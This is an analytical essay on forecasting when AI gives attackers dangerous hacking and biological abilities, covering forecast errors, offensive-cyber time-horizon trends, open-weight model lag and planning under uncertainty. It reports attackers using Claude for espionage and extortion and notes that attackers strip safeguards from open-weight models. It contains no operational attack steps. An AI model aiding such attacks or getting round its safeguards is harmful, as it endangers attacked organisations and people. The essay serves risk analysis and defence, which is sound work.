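AI passed several tests years before the median forecast, so it is tempting to assume that attackers will also gain dangerous abilities sooner than forecasters expect, and to move every forecast date forward. The argument has four premises:

1. AI milestones have tended to arrive earlier than forecasters expected.
2. They will keep arriving early.
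3. Dangerous abilities in real attacks will arrive early too, not just test scores.
4. Forecasters have not underestimated defenders' progress by as much.

The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### Have milestones really arrived early?

AI mostly reached test-score milestones sooner than forecasters expected, including the virology threshold, the median forecast score on Cybench and gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad.

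But these misses share causes, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. If n errors have an average correlation of r with one another, they provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent errors. Twelve errors with an average correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 12/6.5, or fewer than two, independent errors. If forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late, twelve independent forecasts would all be too late about one time in 4,000, while two would both be too late one time in four.

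### Have forecasters already corrected themselves?

If forecasters now allow for fast progress, anyone who shifts their dates earlier corrects the same error twice. Suppose a forecaster who would have said 2033 two years ago now says 2030 because of the recent surprises. A reader who subtracts another three years gets 2027, a date that nobody's evidence supports.

Some forecasters have corrected themselves, including Todd, who did so by the end of 2025 and became more accurate. Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do on several questions. But other forecasters still underestimated progress in 2026. Alexander reports that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI seems to have solved one by September. However, some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think forecasters are especially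 bad at predicting AI.

AI developers have been surprised too. Anthropic had expected that a rival would need at least six months to match Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within a month. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated corporate attack in two of ten runs, one fewer than Mythos Preview.

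Forecasters may also have overcorrected on some questions. After the laboratory trial, they cut their estimate of how many beginners would succeed with AI so sharply that the new figure could easily be too low. A forecast can therefore underestimate AI because its author overcorrected, which is the opposite of the reason given in the premise. It's hard to tell from a forecast's date alone how much its author has already adjusted.

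### Do early test scores mean early attacks?

There is fairly good evidence that attackers use AI in real hacking operations. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed. In one, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to spy on about 30 targets, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In the other, a criminal with little skill used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations and extort them.

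Earlier in 2025, Peters had estimated that the best models could complete six-minute hacking tasks half the time, and longer ones less often. Attackers evidently didn't need a model that could carry out a long attack alone, because a person could direct a less capable one through many short steps.

Hacking also differs from laboratory biology because the AI can do the work itself. An earlier study had found that AI gave people no significant help with hacking. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that the AI agents available by April 2026 give many more people the ability to hack. A beginner can hand an agent a whole hacking task without needing to understand its advice, but still has to do the physical work of growing cells, such as using a pipette.

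So far, though, attackers' use of AI has been less impressive than the test scores. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026) that various groups now use AI agents to break into systems quickly and on a large scale, but that the flaws the agents find are simple and well understood. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) describes research by the security companies Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity in which AI models often fell for decoys. AI attacks were better at breaking in than at later stages.

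The evidence is much weaker for biology. The one large laboratory trial found that AI gave beginners no significant help. Righetti's model divides a lone attacker's work into steps, and an AI system that arrives three years early brings forward only the steps it affects.

### Have forecasters underestimated defenders too?

In March 2026, three prominent security specialists, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them and that most organisations weren't ready (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*).

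However, defenders can use the same models, so forecasters who underestimated AI will also have underestimated some of what defenders can do. Companies already use AI to attack their own systems safely and find weak points before attackers do. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do.

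AI doesn't speed up every part of defence equally, which is the best reason to expect an imbalance between attack and defence. A hospital may learn of a flaw within hours but need months to replace the machine that has it. Vaccines have to go through trials, and legislatures have to pass laws on DNA orders. Attackers have fewer slow steps, although in biology they still have to do slow laboratory work.

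Forecasters in the surveys predicted when AI would pass hacking and virology tests but weren't asked when defenders would reach comparable milestones, so this premise can't be checked the way forecasts of test scores can.

If someone gave the four premises probabilities of 95%, 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true would be only about 24%. The general argument doesn't justify moving every date earlier. Particular attacks could still come early even if it fails, and the case for that is stronger for simple, large-scale hacking than for biological attacks by beginners.

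### Why one correction factor doesn't work

Even someone who accepts all four premises has to decide how far to move each date, and past errors give wildly different answers.

In January 2025, the middle of the survey period, the median forecast for the virology test was "after 2030", at least 72 months away. AI reached the milestone in about three months. The forecast wait was therefore at least 24 times as long as the actual wait, or 69 months too long.

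For Cybench, respondents forecast a score rather than a date, so their error has to be converted into time. They expected the score to rise by 1.11 in log-odds over about a year, and it rose by 2.14. At a steady pace, AI would have made the expected gain in 52% of that time, about six months earlier than forecast. The forecast wait was thus 1.9 times as long as it should have been.

Now suppose that in December 2026 a panel's median date for some new hacking ability is December 2031, five years away. Correcting the forecast gives:

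| Method | Error from the virology test | Error from Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the wait | February 2027 | July 2029 |
| Subtract the error in months | March 2026 | June 2031 |

The results are more than five years apart, and one of them is nine months before the panel gave its forecast.

A correction factor calculated by division is very sensitive to small differences in timing when a milestone arrives soon after the survey. If o3 had come out one month later, the virology factor would have been 18 instead of 24, and if it had come out one month earlier, the factor would have been 36. If a model had passed the test during the survey, no finite factor would have corrected the forecast.

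The two errors also had different causes. Most of the virology error probably came from respondents' outdated picture of existing models. A panel that has seen current scores wouldn't share that picture, so applying the virology factor to its forecasts would correct a mistake it hadn't made. A correction based on the laboratory trial would go in the other direction, towards less help from AI. An average of all these factors wouldn't describe any particular forecast.

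It makes more sense to correct the causes, for example by showing the panel the latest scores and the recent pace of progress.

### Extending the trend in hacking horizons

Another approach is to ignore experts' dates and extend a measured trend. For hacking, the usual measure is the time horizon.

Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, sets out the method, which METR developed for software tasks. Researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert and run the model on all of them. They then fit this curve to the results:

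P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, a is how sharply success falls as tasks get harder, and β is the task's difficulty, measured as the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. The model succeeds half the time when θ equals β, and the task length at which this happens is its 50% horizon. Researchers estimate this horizon for many models, plot the horizons against release dates and fit a steady doubling time.

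A model's time horizon at 80% success is always shorter than its horizon at 50%. If the log-odds of success fell by an invented value of a = 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the 80% horizon would be about a fifth as long, so a model with a three-hour horizon at 50% would have a 36-minute horizon at 80%.

The two best-known sets of estimates differ in their rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives one set. The other is from Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises it in the newsletter *Import AI 452*. Both sets are based on tests that limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model can use on each task.

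| | AISI | Lyptus Research |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Limit per task | 2.5 million tokens | 2 million tokens |
| Human times | Measured for over a third of tasks, estimated by experts for the rest | Estimates for 291 tasks, calibrated by ten professionals |
| Doubling time | 8 months (November 2025 estimate), then 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 months since 2024 |
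| Latest values | Too long to measure reliably (Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5) | 3.1 hours (GPT-5.3 Codex) and 3.2 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |

AISI's tests are running out of tasks that are hard for the newest models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI keeps the limit because models succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon.

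### How well earlier trends predicted later models

AISI's own trends underestimated progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. By the time Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared seven months later, the horizon would have grown to 29 minutes if it doubled every eight months, or 45 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't quite the best hacking model of its time, so the true trend lines were somewhat higher, but still far below the eight-hour tasks that the new models solved.

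The faster estimate doesn't seem to have been a fluke of the sample. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results on software. AISI doesn't know whether the pace changed again or two unusually good models came out together.

Lyptus Research's results also came in above trend, since its two newest models were above both of its fitted lines.

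Peters' earlier estimate seems to have been even further off, but it is a less fair test. In July 2025, Peters estimated that the best model's horizon was six minutes and doubling every five months. On that trend, the horizon would have reached 18 minutes by February 2026, about eight months after the newest model in that study. The Lyptus study found a horizon about ten times as long.

Much of that gap probably comes from changes in the measurement. Peters, a software engineer working without funding, had estimated most task times with AI's help, given each model one attempt and stopped it after at most 25 actions. Peters later announced an extension with tasks based on real software flaws, several runs and a professional's time estimates. The Lyptus study appears to be that extension, because it uses Peters's original five benchmarks and the two Peters had planned to add. Both studies tested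 o3, so comparing the horizons they found for it would show how much the method mattered.

Recent trend extrapolations, like expert forecasts, have underestimated how much progress would accelerate, but their errors have been smaller. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line, and Dean's Cybench curve was off by two points. These were short-range projections, and nobody has yet been able to check a five-year one.

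Longer projections depend heavily on the choice of inputs. The Lyptus study's higher estimate of GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon, 10.5 hours, came from a budget of ten million tokens instead of two million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table shows when models would reach a 40-hour horizon, starting from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026.

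| Starting horizon | Doubling every 9.8 months | Doubling every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | February 2029 | November 2027 |
| 10.5 hours | September 2027 | January 2027 |

All four dates come from one study. A planner should use a range of dates and allow for the pace changing, as it has before.

A 40-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could carry out any week-long attack, either, because the tasks are self-contained and have known solutions. AISI's simulated networks are more realistic, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both, including the industrial one that the earlier version had failed to complete. But nobody defends those networks. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders, which would make them much more expensive and make results depend on the defenders' skill. A horizon measured against a good security team might be far shorter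 and could grow at a different pace.

### When attackers get the same models

The strongest models usually come with safeguards, and companies can ban users who misuse them. Attackers avoid both by waiting for an open-weight model, whose safeguards they can remove. A projection of attackers' abilities therefore has to include the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on a simulated corporate attack. The Lyptus study estimates a lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2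 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

Mythos Preview was released in April 2026, so if open models lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability would appear between August and November 2026. But AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. If they stay on the old trend, which Mythos Preview beat by about seven months, they would reach that level 11 to 14 months after it did, between March and June 2027.

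An attacker's capability depends on a model's price as well as its ability. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. A hypothetical model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 70 independent attempts, though on a real network the failed attempts might alert someone.

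The governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) seem to expect attackers to get these abilities. Their cybersecurity agencies issued a joint warning about AI in June 2026. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict powerful hacking models to well-meaning users.

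### Predictions about a first AI-enabled terror attack

While horizons and lags concern attackers' capability, a few forecasts concern their actual behavior, which is harder to predict but closer to what matters.

In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* made nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted terrorist attack might happen, using hacking or biological or chemical weapons. It also described two hypothetical attacks and examined which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack.

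The computer scientist Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explained the group's thinking in an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). The group counts an attack as "major" if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds it took from laws on advanced AI. Casper expects the attack to involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

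The thresholds are clear enough to tell whether they have been met. The expectation about the model is less demanding than it looks, because it rules out only a closed model with good safeguards. After an attack, many people would take the attack as proof that the safeguards were poor. The prediction would be a better test if an independent group rated each model's safeguards before any attack.

Predictions about how a first attack will happen also can't be scored until one happens. If none occurs by 2035, that will be weak evidence about which kind of model attackers would have used.

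The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made an easier forecast to check when it predicted that an AI-enabled attack would be serious enough for NATO or the United Nations to call an urgent meeting. A scheduled debate, like the one the UN Security Council held in September 2025, wouldn't count. But like forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings, this one is partly about how an institution will behave. Diplomats might meet over a minor attack by a rival state and ignore a more damaging one by criminals.

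CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. This forecast and the Belfer Center's predictions could both prove accurate. Better propaganda might add a few recruits every month for years without causing any event that passes the Belfer thresholds, and one major attack could still occur during that time.

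### AI systems as forecasters

Human panels are slow, and the best AI models have often changed by the time researchers publish the panels' forecasts. To address this, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of AI forecasts in September 2026. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the system runs every week, and each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

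The dashboard reports the median forecast of four models. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Only two companies made them, so their errors are probably related. Their median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 6%, with individual answers ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts had given 2% on a similar question a few months earlier.

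AI has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute cites as a reason to take these numbers seriously. But ForecastBench consists of ordinary questions that resolve fairly soon, and the dashboard's questions differ from them in three ways.

Some of these questions are conditional. Alexander writes that when the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. A new benchmark should give a clearer answer in a few months.

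Even an accurate conditional forecast may not help a government decide what to do. If attacks lead governments to pass stricter AI laws, years with strict laws may also have more attacks, although the laws don't cause them. The institute uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which nobody can do with real attacks. Skill at the game may not carry over to the real world.

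The questions also depend on AI progress, which both AI and human forecasters have underestimated, and they concern events so rare that nobody can check the probabilities directly.

The weekly runs do allow some indirect checks. The models give an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance within 12 months and a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030, which implies that the average yearly risk after the first year is more than ten times higher. Readers can check whether the explanations justify such a steep rise. They can also watch for a long run of small increases, which would suggest that the models react too slowly to news. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't revise a probability upwards in a predictable way.

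For now, the dashboard is probably most useful for noticing changes and quickly comparing assumptions. Its skill on ordinary questions justifies preferring it to a guess, but not trusting it over a careful human panel when forecasting a rare harm.

### Planning when the date is uncertain

Someone building a defence needs to know the chance that a capability will arrive early, as well as the median date. Suppose a hospital group needs three years to replace its old computer systems, and a panel's median date for AI that can easily break into them is five years away. The panel also gives a 10% chance that such AI will arrive within one year.

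If the group plans on the median forecast, it will start work in two years and finish just in time, whereas planning on the early case means starting now.

| | AI arrives after one year | AI arrives after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Start in two years | Four unprotected years | No unprotected years |
| Start now | Two unprotected years | No unprotected years, but the new systems are ready two years before they are needed |

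Starting now doesn't fully protect the group in the early case, because a three-year job can't be finished in one year, but it halves the time the group is unprotected.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the work costs $30 million, the new systems cost $2 million a year to maintain, and each unprotected year causes $20 million of damage. If AI arrives after one year, waiting causes an extra $40 million of damage. If AI arrives after five years, starting now wastes about $7 million: $4 million on two years of maintenance and about $3 million in interest at 5%, because the group spends the $30 million two years sooner.

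Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that it is better to waste effort preparing for AI-driven hacking than to be unprepared. The early case alone does not justify spending $7 million, because it has only a 10% chance, and 10% of $40 million is $4 million.

Counting the years in between changes the answer. Suppose the chance of arrival is 10% in each of the first five years, which fits both of the panel's figures. Starting now avoids two unprotected years if AI arrives in any of the first three years, 1.5 years on average if it arrives in the fourth, and half a year if it arrives in the fifth. The expected reduction is 0.1 × (2 + 2 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.5), or 0.8 years, which is worth $16 million. The group should start now, although neither the median nor the 10% figure alone would have justified it.

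Correcting the panel's date wouldn't change the decision. If the chance were 15% in each of those years, which puts the median a little over three years away, the expected saving from starting now would be $24 million instead of $16 million. Doubts about whether the test reflects real attacks matter more. If there is only a 50% chance that AI with this ability leads to attacks on hospitals, the expected saving falls from $16 million to $8 million, barely more than the cost.

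The group could also pay for the first year's work now and decide on the rest of the $30 million a year later, when it will know whether the early case has happened. If it has, the group will be no further behind than if it had committed the full amount at the start.
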